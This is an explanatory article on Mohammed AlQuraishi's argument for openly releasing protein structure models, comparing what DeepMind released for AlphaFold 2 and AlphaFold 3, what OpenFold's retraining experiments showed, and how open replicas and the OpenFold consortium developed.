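# Mohammed AlQuraishi's case for openly releasing protein structure models and code

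## What can be released with a protein structure model, and what AlphaFold's developers released

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, argues that developers of AI systems for predicting protein structure should publish the systems themselves, not just descriptions of them or websites that run them. He studied computer engineering at Santa Clara University and earned a doctorate in biology at Stanford. In 2018, while a research fellow at Harvard, he presented one of the first "end-to-end" structure predictors, a single trainable network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from data on its sequence. Earlier methods had chained several programs together. In 2021, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, he founded OpenFold with Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz to rebuild Google DeepMind's AlphaFold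 2 and release the parts that DeepMind had not.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicted protein shapes so well that its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind described its 2021 release as "open sourcing", and *Nature*'s news pages called AlphaFold 3 open source in 2024, but the two releases included quite different things and neither included everything. The word "open" is too imprecise here, because whether a scientist can check a model, adapt it or use it inside a company depends on which parts the developer has released and on what terms.

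### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 types, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. For example, myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket's shape lets the iron bind and release oxygen.

Biologists can determine the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply, but measuring its shape is harder. In X-ray crystallography, the conventional method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays, which can take months or years for a difficult protein. Newer methods can be faster but are still expensive. After decades of this work, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, holds about 200,000.

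This is why computing the shape from the sequence is appealing. A chain can fold in so many ways that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, so prediction software needs a shortcut, and the most productive one comes from evolution. The software searches databases for related sequences, many of them from other species, and lines them up in a grid called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Each row is one protein, and each column holds the equivalent position in all of them. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one will often do damage unless a matching mutation occurs at the other, so the two columns tend to change together over evolutionary time. Finding that pattern across many related proteins suggests that the two positions are close together in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

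*Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 uses this clue in two stages. The first stage takes the sequence and the MSA and builds a representation of every pair of amino acids, which the network can use to estimate which pairs are likely to be close. The second stage treats each amino acid as a separate object and computes the rotation and shift that put it in place, which gives coordinates for the atoms. The model also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its developers advise against interpreting the predicted shape where the score is below 50, except as a sign that this stretch may have no fixed shape.

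Researchers test such methods in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind trial held every two years. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet made public, and the entrants send in predictions. The first AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with an average error of under one ångström over the best-predicted 95% of each protein. That is less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. CASP results are strong evidence of accuracy, but the trial requires very little disclosure, so a team can win without releasing the program that made its predictions.

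### The parts of a release

A protein structure model consists of files and know-how, and its developer can publish some of these and withhold the rest. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training. Training code produces the weights, and inference code uses them to make predictions.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | What is hard or impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and the reported accuracy; rebuild the model, if the paper is detailed enough | Understanding where the predictions come from |
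| Web server | Get predictions with no hardware or programming, within the operator's limits | Use by scientists who cannot install the software |
| Inference code | See exactly how the calculation runs; run it locally, given weights | Large batches, private runs, use as a component of other software |
| Weights | Make actual predictions with the inference code; probe where the model fails | Any prediction from the code alone |
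| Training code | Train the model again, from scratch or on new data | Experiments on how the model learns; new variants, unless outsiders write the code themselves |
| Training data | Repeat the original training; see what the model had already learned from | A like-for-like retraining |
| Licence | Use the other parts lawfully, for the purposes it allows | Commercial use in particular, even with every file in hand |

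Inference code and weights are useful only together, and the weights take more resources to produce. AlphaFold 2's weights fill only about 3.5 gigabytes, but in *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) needed roughly 50,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) to train an equivalent model from scratch.

For some users, a server can replace both. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper, told the trade publication GEN in June 2024 that a cell biologist studying one pair of interacting proteins can enter a few jobs by hand, but someone developing new methods needs to run predictions in bulk, which a server with a daily quota doesn't allow.

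A research group that has the weights and writes a training routine can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Many groups did this with AlphaFold 2. However, fine-tuning starts from what the model has already learned, so it cannot show what the model would have learned from different data. To find that out, researchers have to retrain the model from random weights, which requires training code and a training set.

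"Training data" can mean the raw sequences and measured structures, which for AlphaFold 2 came entirely from public databases, or the processed data that the model is trained on, mainly multiple sequence alignments (MSAs), which have to be computed. A developer can truthfully say that it trained on public data but, by not releasing the MSAs, leave everyone else to repeat a very large calculation.

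Licences apply separately to each part, and four are relevant to AlphaFold. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, allows any use, including commercial use. The Creative Commons licence CC BY also allows any use, as long as users give credit. CC BY-NC adds a ban on commercial use, and CC BY-NC-SA also requires anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms. A fully open release, which OpenFold aims for, consists of weights, inference code, training code and training data, all under licences that allow any use.

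### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind put the AlphaFold 2 inference code online on 15 July 2021 under Apache 2.0. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's copy of the original file, *LICENSE* (2021), confirms this. The release included the trained weights and a script for running predictions on new sequences. The accompanying paper had 61 pages of supplementary material on the architecture and training procedure.

VIB, a Flemish life-science institute, says in *Publications, GitHub code and database* that running the model requires almost 2 terabytes of storage, because the software searches large sequence databases to build each MSA. Prediction is quick once the MSA is ready. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues reported that it took just over a minute on one GPU for a protein of 400 amino acids. At that rate, a single machine could process more than a thousand such proteins a day.

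DeepMind first released the weights under a CC BY-NC licence, so a drug company could read and reuse the code but could not lawfully use the weights it needed to run in its own business. In early 2022 DeepMind changed the licence to CC BY. Google DeepMind's *Releases* page for AlphaFold lists the change under version 2.1.2 and notes that the weights themselves did not change. OpenFold was founded partly to give pharmaceutical companies a model they could use, and the new licence made that aim redundant.

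DeepMind did not release the training code or the MSAs it had computed for training. Outsiders could run AlphaFold 2, examine its parts and build it into other software, but without them they could not readily train a new version. DeepMind itself soon retrained the model on complexes of several proteins to make AlphaFold-Multimer, the leading predictor for such complexes at the time.

Anyone with enough engineers and computers could recreate the withheld parts of AlphaFold 2, but few academic laboratories had either. The paper was thorough enough for the OpenFold team to reproduce the architecture exactly, so DeepMind's weights run in OpenFold's code and vice versa. Recreating the data took more resources. The team's public set of multiple sequence alignments (MSAs) required four million hours of donated computing. That figure is not directly comparable with the 50,000 GPU hours of training,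 since sequence database searches run on ordinary processors, but it explains why most groups never tried.

DeepMind also began publishing predictions in bulk in July 2021, together with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). As of autumn 2026, the institute's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures, over a thousand times the number that laboratories have measured. In 2022, when the database held 214 million structures, the institute estimated that about 80% were accurate enough for at least some applications. The database may be enough for a biologist who wants the likely shape of a catalogued protein, but it does not help with newly designed proteins or give access to the model.

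### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and ligands, which are molecules that bind to proteins. Many drugs are ligands, so the model had clear commercial value. Isomorphic had full access to it and the right to use it commercially.

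Everyone else got the paper, with pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run), and access to a web server. The server was for non-commercial use only. It accepted only ligands from a fixed list, so users could not enter their own molecules, such as a candidate drug. It allowed 10 jobs a day at launch and 20 soon afterwards. At 20 a day, a screen of 10,000 protein pairs would take 500 days.

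More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind said it would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The code appeared on 11 November 2024. Tom Goddard announced the release on a University of California, San Francisco mailing list (*AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard 2024). He wrote that the software was for non-commercial use and that getting the weights required filling in a form and waiting two or three days for approval.

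Google DeepMind still distributes the AlphaFold 3 weights through a request form, on much tighter conditions than any it attached to AlphaFold 2. Under the form's terms as of April 2026, the weights are free for non-commercial work by universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies. Recipients may not use them for research on behalf of a company or share them outside their own organisation. Each copy contains a unique identifier tied to the request, which would allow Google to trace a leaked file to the person who asked for it. Google grants access at its "sole discretion", so it can refuse an applicant who meets every condition. According to Understanding AI, the terms also prohibit fine-tuning.

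DeepMind has since loosened the code's licence. It first released the code under the non-commercial CC BY-NC-SA licence, which the request form still named in April 2026. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* README listed the licence as Apache 2.0. A company may now run and modify the AlphaFold 3 inference code for profit, but the code can't make predictions without weights, and DeepMind's weights remain closed to companies. The server also remains non-commercial and offers a narrower choice of ligands than the downloadable version. The licence change would mainly help a firm that had trained its own compatible weights.

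Such a firm would have to work without DeepMind's training code, since the published package covers only inference, and without the training set. That set is far larger than AlphaFold 2's. It includes many more MSAs, and DeepMind supplemented the measured structures with tens of millions that AlphaFold 2 had predicted with high confidence.

Training one model on another's predictions is ordinary practice in this field. Ahdritz and colleagues also did it. Their training set combined about 132,000 distinct measured structures with predictions they made by running AlphaFold 2 on some 270,000 MSAs. Under the AlphaFold 3 terms, nobody may use that model's output to train a similar model for predicting the structures of biological molecules. A university laboratory that holds the weights legitimately can run the model as often as its hardware allows and publish the results, but cannot use them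 to build an open successor.

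## The scientific argument: checking, studying and retraining models

AlQuraishi's scientific case for open release combines three claims that he made at different times, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The most familiar claim is that outsiders must be able to check published results. They can test a trained network only by running it on cases the developers did not choose, or by rebuilding it from a full description. If a paper allows neither, readers have to trust the developers' reported results.

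He also holds that a trained model is itself worth studying. DeepMind's researchers wrote the procedure for training AlphaFold but did not specify what it would learn, and nobody can work that out just by reading the model's weights. Finding out takes experiments, some of which need the training code and data as well as the weights.

He also claims that journals should hold companies and academics to the same standard. Readers assume that every paper in a journal has passed the same scrutiny, whoever wrote it. If the editors require code from a university group but not from a company, that assumption is false, and other authors can cite the exception as a precedent for withholding their own code.

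A company that keeps its model secret and submits no paper doesn't break any rule about checking or equal treatment. Other scientists can't study the model, but a developer could agree that its model is worth studying and still decide that the drawbacks of releasing it outweigh the benefits.

### From complaint to approval, 2020 to 2021

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post from December 2020, AlQuraishi criticized DeepMind for explaining too little about its method. He wrote that its presentation at the CASP conference "barely resembled a methods talk". Two years earlier, DeepMind had given two talks on the first AlphaFold, detailed enough for many groups to reproduce it right away, and had answered questions freely at a poster session. He warned that withholding details this time "stands to poison the well of goodwill in the community", and hoped that the coming paper would correct this.

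In the same post, AlQuraishi agreed with the CASP organisers that AlphaFold 2 had solved structure prediction for single protein chains. He had worried that the year's proteins might have been easy, or that a good median might hide some bad failures, but the CASP data resolved both concerns. The organisers rated the proteins harder than those of the previous few rounds. On a scale where 100 is perfect, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4, and only five of its 93 predictions fell below 70. AlQuraishi could establish all this without any of DeepMind's code because CASP's organisers had run the test. But he had to guess at the method from the slides, and he warned that he could be wrong about the details and about which of them mattered most.

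By July 2021 DeepMind had published the paper, the weights and the inference code. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi wrote that he was "very happy" with how DeepMind had handled the matter. He said it had planned the release well before RoseTTAFold, a rival model from academics, appeared. He found it "humorous" that some observers thought DeepMind had released its code only because academics had just produced that model. He had reviewed the papers for publication, so he was in a position to know, though he gives no further evidence in the post.

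In 2021, a full description and a working model were enough for AlQuraishi's approval, even without training code or a licence for companies. OpenFold later set itself a stricter standard.

In his post, AlQuraishi was most amazed that AlphaFold 2 performed almost as well without the component that processes positions in three-dimensional space. He knew this from the developers' own ablation, a test in which they remove one part of the system and measure how much its performance drops. Outsiders still could not readily run such tests themselves, because they usually require training the altered model from scratch.

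### What retraining OpenFold revealed

Ahdritz and colleagues ran experiments of this kind once they had OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2 that they could train. They first had to show that the copy behaved like the original. They tested both on nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, an online service that continuously assesses structure predictors, and measured mean lDDT-Cα scores of 0.913 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.911 for OpenFold. This score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distances between nearby amino acids in the prediction with those in the measured structure.

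The model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU hours, or 3% of the full training run, and about 95% in 2,500. On the team's 44 GPUs, 1,500 GPU hours takes about a day and a half, while the full run takes nearly seven weeks. Repeating the full run for every experiment would have taken far too long, but the researchers could train many models briefly from scratch, each on different data, and compare them.

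They first reduced the amount of training data, drawing random subsets of 1,000 to 17,000 protein chains from the measured structures and training a new model on each for at least 7,000 steps. They left out the AlphaFold 2 predictions that normally supplement the training set, because AlphaFold 2 had been trained on the full archive and its predictions would have reintroduced information from the excluded structures.

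When trained on 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the data, the model scored above 0.81. A model trained on all the data peaked at 0.83, after 20,000 steps. With only 1,000 chains, the score was still 0.64. The paper compares this with the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018, after training on more than 100,000 chains. That comparison probably favors the newer design, because the two scores come from different proteins and CASP picks difficult ones. The models in the short runs also didn't learn some things that full training teaches, such as the rarer local shapes. Still, the result suggests that AlphaFold 2's design contributed more to its accuracy than the size of its training set did.

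Random subsets are smaller than the full archive but nearly as varied, so to test whether the model could handle unfamiliar shapes, the team removed whole families of structure. They used CATH, a catalogue that sorts protein domains (compact units within a protein) by shape. CATH has four classes, which depend mainly on how much of the domain consists of helices, where the chain coils, and sheets, where stretches of chain lie side by side. The classes are divided into 42 architectures and then 1,385 topologies, which describe the arrangement in increasing detail. The researchers set some topologies or architectures aside for testing, then trained models on shrinking shares of the rest. The table gives each model's mean score on the CAMEO proteins.

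| Share of the remaining groups used in training | Training set cut by topology | Training set cut by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Halving the number of topologies in the training data reduced performance only a little, but cutting it to a tenth reduced it a lot. Variety also mattered more than the number of chains. A model trained on a tenth of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random.

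In the hardest test, the team removed almost all of one structural class from the training data, training one model on 15,400 chains made mainly of helices and another on 21,100 made mainly of sheets. Both models scored above 0.7 on domains that contain plenty of each.

The models look weaker when judged on individual proteins. The helix-trained model accurately predicted the helices of a rice protein, but in a human protein made mostly of sheets, it failed to form proper sheets and added a small helix that should not have been there. The sheet-trained model made the opposite mistakes. Neither failed completely. The helix-trained model could trace roughly the right path for a sheet, but it did not place the atoms precisely enough for standard software to recognise one. AlQuraishi told GEN in 2024 that the system could still predict the "rough geometry" of sheets after training only on helices.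 This is fair, except that the "mainly helix" training set contained a small proportion of sheets.

Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from how short stretches of sequence and alignment correspond to short stretches of structure, and depends less on having seen a similar overall fold. They caution that multiple sequence alignments already contain a good deal of information about structure, so these results may not carry over to molecules that lack this evolutionary record.

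The team also examined the model at intervals during training. The model learned helices first, then sheets, then rarer shapes. It could predict fragments ten amino acids long fairly well while its predictions of whole proteins were still almost entirely wrong.

Researchers could not have run any of these experiments with DeepMind's published weights, because DeepMind trained the model on all the data, including sheets. Weights saved at the end of training also don't show the order in which the model learned.

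Weights are enough to study how a finished model behaves. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* (2026), a review, describes a test of AlphaFold 3 by Masters and colleagues. They altered the amino acids that form a protein's binding site and had the model predict where the bound molecule would go. The predictions suggested that the model was relying partly on memorised training examples. Drug designers would want to know this, and to test for it they need only be able to run the model on inputs they choose.

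### The AlphaFold 3 protest and *Nature*'s reply

When AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* in May 2024, outsiders could run it on their own inputs only through DeepMind's server, within narrow limits. AlQuraishi told GEN the next month that work on the successes and failures of AlphaFold 2 had been "incredibly valuable". He said nobody could do the same for AlphaFold 3 until DeepMind released the weights "or someone reproduces their results". A working copy would also let researchers train new variants, possibly on private data.

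AlQuraishi was asking for more than in 2020, when a proper account of the method would have answered his complaint. AlphaFold 3 came with a paper and pseudocode, but he now wanted the model itself. He also criticised the journal for a "seemingly double standard" that requires academics, but not an industrial laboratory, to provide their source code. He worried that this might lower standards of openness across the field.

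Ten other researchers had already protested in an open letter to *Nature*'s editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), posted on 11 May, three days after the paper came out. The final version (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,082 endorsers. AlQuraishi and his OpenFold co-founders, Bouatta and Ahdritz, are not among its authors or endorsers. AlQuraishi made much the same criticism of *Nature* in public, so his absence is poor evidence that he disagreed with the letter, but its wording is not his.

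The letter's central complaint was that nobody outside the companies could test the paper's main claims. For instance, the server accepted only a fixed list of ligands, so outside researchers could not check its predictions for new drug-like molecules. Dunbrack, a co-author of the letter, had repeatedly asked for the code while reviewing the paper but did not get it. He and his co-authors accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company using a journal's reputation for a disclosure that they thought belonged on its own website. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised the academic release after more than 500 people had signed. The timing suggests that the protest had some effect, though it does not show what the companies would have done otherwise.

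Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, defended the journal's decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*. She said that the journal accepts some papers without open code after weighing factors that include biosecurity, and then works with authors on alternatives "that will support reproducibility", such as pseudocode. *Nature* also defended the decision in an unsigned editorial about a week after receiving the letter. According to GEN, the journal pointed out that most research worldwide is privately funded and never appears in peer-reviewed journals, and argued that journals should work with companies to get more of it published.

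The editorial's argument has some merit, because other scientists are better off with a partly disclosed model than an undisclosed one, if those are the only options. But this is a reason for the company to publish somewhere, and it doesn't explain why a peer-reviewed journal should waive its usual requirement. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, proposed that DeepMind should have posted the work as a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, until it released everything needed to reproduce the results. Readers would have had the same pseudocode without the journal's endorsement, though DeepMind might not have written such a thorough account for a preprint.

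The charge of a double standard is harder to prove. The written policy does not distinguish between companies and universities. According to the editorial, as quoted by Wankowicz and colleagues, the editors consider any reason for withholding code and "reserve the right to decline the paper if important code is unavailable". To show unequal treatment, the critics would need a comparable academic paper that *Nature* had rejected for missing code. Neither the letter nor AlQuraishi's remarks to GEN included one, so he was sensible to hedge the charge with "seemingly". However, the editors defended the exception by citing the importance of working with the private sector, a justification no university group could use.

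### Whether a paper without code is enough

Skipper's claim that pseudocode supports reproduction was soon tested in practice. Wankowicz and colleagues had predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working model would take months, and that even then people might not be able to validate the result.

Quanta Magazine reported in May 2024 that, by the developers' own analysis, AlphaFold 3 was about 76% accurate at predicting how proteins bind small molecules, compared with 52% for the best alternative tools.

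Several teams nevertheless built versions within months. When DeepMind released its code on 11 November 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese technology company Baidu and the San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery already had models based on AlphaFold 3, according to Best of AI, a news digest. None of the three models was then licensed for commercial work such as drug discovery. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* (2026) evaluates Chai Discovery's model, Chai-1, among others selected for their strong results in recent tests.

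Boltz-1, from a group based mainly at MIT, followed on 19 November 2024, just over six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) report "Alphafold3-level accuracy" in the abstract of *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*. They released the training code, inference code, weights and datasets under the MIT licence, which allows any use, so Boltz-1 was more open than AlphaFold 2 had ever been. Regina Barzilay, one of the Boltz-1 authors, had endorsed the letter to *Nature*.

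ByteDance's model, Protenix, became more open over time. By the end of December 2024, it came with weights, inference code and training code under the Apache 2.0 licence (Gharaie Amirabadi, *From AlphaFold3 to Protenix*, 2024). ByteDance's technical report, *Protenix*, claims state-of-the-art results for proteins bound to small molecules, other proteins, and DNA or RNA. The Daily Pac's *ByteDance Releases Protenix-v1* (2026) reported that the February 2026 version performed at AlphaFold 3's level with matching training data, model size and computing per prediction.

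Most of these claims of parity come from the developers. Comparisons by other researchers are less favourable, at least for antibodies, which are important as drugs and difficult to predict. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark called FoldBench, in which AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes Boltz-2, released in 2025, as more accurate than Boltz-1 but slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3.

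*Nature* was therefore right that a detailed paper can be enough for a capable team to build a similar model, though as the critics said, it takes months of work. The clearest evidence comes from the versions that existed by November 2024, because later ones could draw on DeepMind's inference code. Some teams also took much longer than others. AlQuraishi's group, which had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2, released only a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

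A replica is not much help in checking AlphaFold 3 itself. If the replica performs worse, the original paper may have overstated its results or left something out, or the replicators may have made a mistake. The OpenFold team had this problem even with AlphaFold 2, whose paper was unusually thorough. They started from the same database as DeepMind and followed its description of how to select alignments, but ended up with 270,262 where DeepMind had reported 355,993. They suspected an ambiguous step in the instructions. Some of their training runs also stalled for a long time at a score between 0.30 and 0.35. They fixed this by changing the procedure, but could not tell whether the fault lay in their code or in AlphaFold 2's algorithm. With DeepMind's training code, they could probably have found out.

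Because DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's weights, the OpenFold team could load them into its own code and check whether the predictions matched. This test separates mistakes in rebuilding the network from mistakes in training it. The first teams to replicate AlphaFold 3 couldn't run it, because nobody outside DeepMind and Isomorphic had that model's weights until November 2024.

A good replica may serve as well as the original for research on how this type of model works, and AlQuraishi allows for that with the phrase "or someone reproduces their results." But testing AlphaFold 3's own reliability still requires DeepMind's weights. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examined whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different types of computer chip and found that the top-ranked prediction can change even with the same random starting point. The study's inputs, code and outputs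 are public, but anyone who wants to repeat the runs has to apply to Google DeepMind for the weights.

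## The access argument: academic research, industry and who pays for open models

AlQuraishi was worried about what DeepMind's success would do to university research two years before he criticised the company for withholding its methods. His 2018 blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* described "existential angst" among the academics at that year's CASP conference, where the first AlphaFold had just won. He wrote that he didn't know whether structure prediction had a future as an academic field, or whether the best work would move to industrial laboratories, "with mere breadcrumbs left for academic groups".

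AlQuraishi put much of the blame on academics themselves. Dozens of university groups had worked on the problem for decades, but DeepMind beat them all with about ten researchers, which he called "a serious indictment of academic science". Most groups kept their methods secret until the CASP results came out every two years, so they kept rediscovering one another's ideas. For example, Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict the distances between amino acids, while Yang Zhang's had better software for turning cruder predictions into a folded shape. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. University laboratories also had almost no software engineers on competitive pay, and he credited engineering with about half of AlphaFold's improvement.

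AlQuraishi was even harsher about drug companies. Some had private collections of measured structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families, yet they had spent almost nothing on structure prediction. He called their executives "clueless, rudderless, and asleep at the helm".

AlQuraishi did not ask DeepMind to release its model. He reported that the company had no plans to publish the source code, but he found it "generally forthcoming" about its method. He urged academics to welcome the newcomers and learn from their engineering.

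### Using models and building them

Academics could lose out to industry in two ways. They might lack access to good models, which a company can fix by releasing them, as DeepMind largely did with AlphaFold 2. Or they might be unable to build such models themselves because they lack engineers, computers and data. Even a full release would not fix the second problem, because the company would still decide what to build next.

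In 2018 AlQuraishi worried mainly about building models, and he returned to this at the end of *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* in December 2020. He attributed DeepMind's success first to the AlphaFold team's talent and then to the way the company organised its research. Experienced professionals worked towards one goal for years with few administrative duties, whereas in universities students and postdocs come and go, and each has to build an individual reputation. The AlphaFold 2 abstract named 18 joint first authors, which he took as evidence of incentives "wholly foreign to academia". He suggested that funders try a few similar concentrated efforts on other problems.

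He also thought that this way of working had a drawback. If many laboratories had taken ten years to solve the problem, they would have published a wide range of ideas along the way, some of them useful elsewhere. DeepMind would publish only the approach that worked. He added that he would not trade AlphaFold 2 for those ideas. Still, the wider range of ideas is a reason to keep academic groups in the field even if companies release everything they finish.

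He advised those groups to work out what DeepMind would do next and mostly avoid it. The company liked famous problems with a clear measure of success and plenty of data, so academics would be safer studying how a chain folds, or questions that are hard even to define, such as what a protein does. Anyone who did work on a likely DeepMind target should publish between CASP rounds and build tools also useful for other problems. He wrote that for researchers who mainly wanted to do some good in the world, working on the same problems as DeepMind "seems redundant".

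Within a year AlQuraishi was rebuilding AlphaFold 2. Despite the apparent reversal, the copy was not redundant, because it supplied the training code and alignments that DeepMind had held back.

### The OpenFold consortium

OpenFold released its first model on 22 June 2022, along with the first 400,000 proteins in its alignment dataset. According to Understanding AI, it announced the same day that pharmaceutical companies would help fund further work in return for a say in its direction. The Open Molecular Software Foundation hosts the project, which is now a non-profit consortium of companies, universities and other organisations.

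Member companies get early access to the models for internal use, and they vote on research priorities. Everyone else gets the models when OpenFold releases them, with the source code and training data, and may use them commercially. Companies can also help the research team by testing a model on their own measurements, which they rarely publish, and reporting how well it did. Their computers are more convenient for long training runs than those of the national laboratories, which limit jobs to a day or a week.

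Mallory Tollefson, OpenFold's business development manager, told Understanding AI in December 2025 that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing. AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset had cost around $15 million to make. If both figures are right, data accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total, so a developer that publishes its code but not its data leaves outsiders to pay most of the cost.

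Understanding AI argues that $17 million split 37 ways is cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic Labs. That averages about $460,000 each, though the figure is an illustration, not a membership fee. Some of the computing also came from outside industry. In the technical report on its latest model, the OpenFold team thanks the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of Bristol, as well as the drug company Novo Nordisk and others.

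The same report names 64 contributors. Sixteen are in the core team, and most of the rest work for companies or for Lawrence Livermore. The core team includes Jennifer Wei, a full-time software engineer who used to work at Google. AlQuraishi had said in 2018 that universities lacked people like her. OpenFold therefore shows that academics can lead a project on this scale if they can bring in enough partners, but not that an ordinary university laboratory could do the same alone.

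### OpenFold3

OpenFold skipped the number two so that its next model's number would match AlphaFold 3's. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that the new model was more "finicky" to train than its predecessor, because it has to handle several types of molecule and improving it on one can make it worse on another.

The consortium released a preview in October 2025. OpenFold said the training set contained more than 300,000 measured structures plus a large synthetic database. The preview had an Apache 2.0 licence, but the team's release notes listed the training dataset as still to come. OpenFold released the dataset with a second preview in March 2026. It says the package now consists of weights, inference code, training code, training data and evaluation scripts, all under permissive licences. By any ordinary standard that is a fully open release, although OpenFold's documentation still described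 the model as a preview in August 2026.

The team made most of the synthetic data by predicting the structures of about 13 million protein sequences twice each, using AlphaFold 2's weights in OpenFold's own code, and keeping the prediction with the higher confidence score. It could do this because DeepMind had released those weights for any use. AlphaFold 3's terms don't allow the next group that wants to build an open model to do the same, so the ability to build one generation of models can depend on access to the previous one.

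The final training of OpenFold3 used 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs, compared with 44 GPUs for the first OpenFold. Any laboratory may now retrain OpenFold3 from scratch, but few have that much hardware.

In OpenFold's README, the team says it is aiming for a "bitwise reproduction" of AlphaFold 3, meaning a copy exact to the last digit. It had to work from the paper for training, because DeepMind has never released the training code. According to the technical report, the team adapted the procedure in the paper's supplement with some changes, such as dropping a final fine-tuning stage. The team doesn't say in either document whether it also consulted DeepMind's inference code, which had been public for almost a year before the first preview. It thanks the AlphaFold 3 team for discussions and feedback.

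The technical report compares the second preview with AlphaFold 3 on several published tests.

| What the model predicts | OpenFold3's second preview against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Level or ahead |
| Single DNA or RNA molecules | Slightly behind |
| Proteins bound to other proteins | Slightly behind |
| Proteins bound to DNA | Slightly behind |
| Proteins bound to RNA | Level or ahead |
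| Proteins bound to small molecules | Behind, but closer than the first preview |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Behind, and improves less with repeated attempts |

Most of the differences in the first five rows are within statistical variation. For small molecules, the gap narrows if each model is judged on its best prediction instead of the one it ranks highest, because OpenFold3 often generates a good structure but ranks a worse one above it. The better prediction is of little use to a chemist who has no measured structure to identify it by.

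The first preview matched AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules. The second is slightly behind it on DNA and RNA, but the tests were different, so the model has not necessarily got worse. The team did find that a software fault had degraded some of the predicted RNA structures used for training, and it put corrected ones in the public dataset.

The OpenFold3 team calls its model the best "academic" reproduction of AlphaFold 3. That wording excludes Protenix-v1, made by the company ByteDance, which the team's report concedes is a stronger competitor than the other reproductions. The team also calls OpenFold3 the only reproduction that outsiders can train from scratch and that comes near AlphaFold 3's accuracy. Boltz-1's developers had released their training code and data in 2024, so this claim depends on whether Boltz-1's accuracy counts as near AlphaFold 3's. The accuracy comparisons come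 from the OpenFold3 team's own tests, though the team has published the code for running them.

### "A bit more of a true open source advocate"

In an interview between December 2025 and April 2026, Understanding AI asked AlQuraishi why he had stayed in academia instead of founding a start-up. He said he wanted to pursue basic questions that might not make money for decades, such as how to simulate an entire living cell on a computer. He also said that watching large language models become increasingly restricted had shown him how much open source mattered. "It's not something that I thought I cared about all that much," he said, but he had "become a bit more of a true open source advocate".

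By then he had been running an open-source project for more than four years, so his reasons had changed more than his conduct. OpenFold began with practical aims, such as filling the gaps in DeepMind's release and making the software easier to use. Someone could support those aims without thinking that developers should release their models as a matter of principle. His later remark goes further, but he qualified it with "a bit more" and did not say that every model should be open.

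### DeepMind's commercial interest

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance making AlphaFold 3 accessible to scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic Labs. This is a serious objection to any demand for full release. AlphaFold 3 was expensive to develop, and Alphabet would have had less reason to fund it or let DeepMind publish the method if rivals could have used it freely from the first day.

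AlquRaishi's earlier writing gives the objection some support. In 2018 he wrote that who made an advance mattered less than the fact that someone had made it, and in 2020 that he would far rather have DeepMind in the field than not. He also expected trouble over small molecules. Because they are commercially valuable, he predicted, DeepMind would make a serious push to model how they bind to proteins, and the results might end up in specialised journals or "entirely locked up from view". DeepMind withheld the model when it published AlphaFold 3 in Nature.

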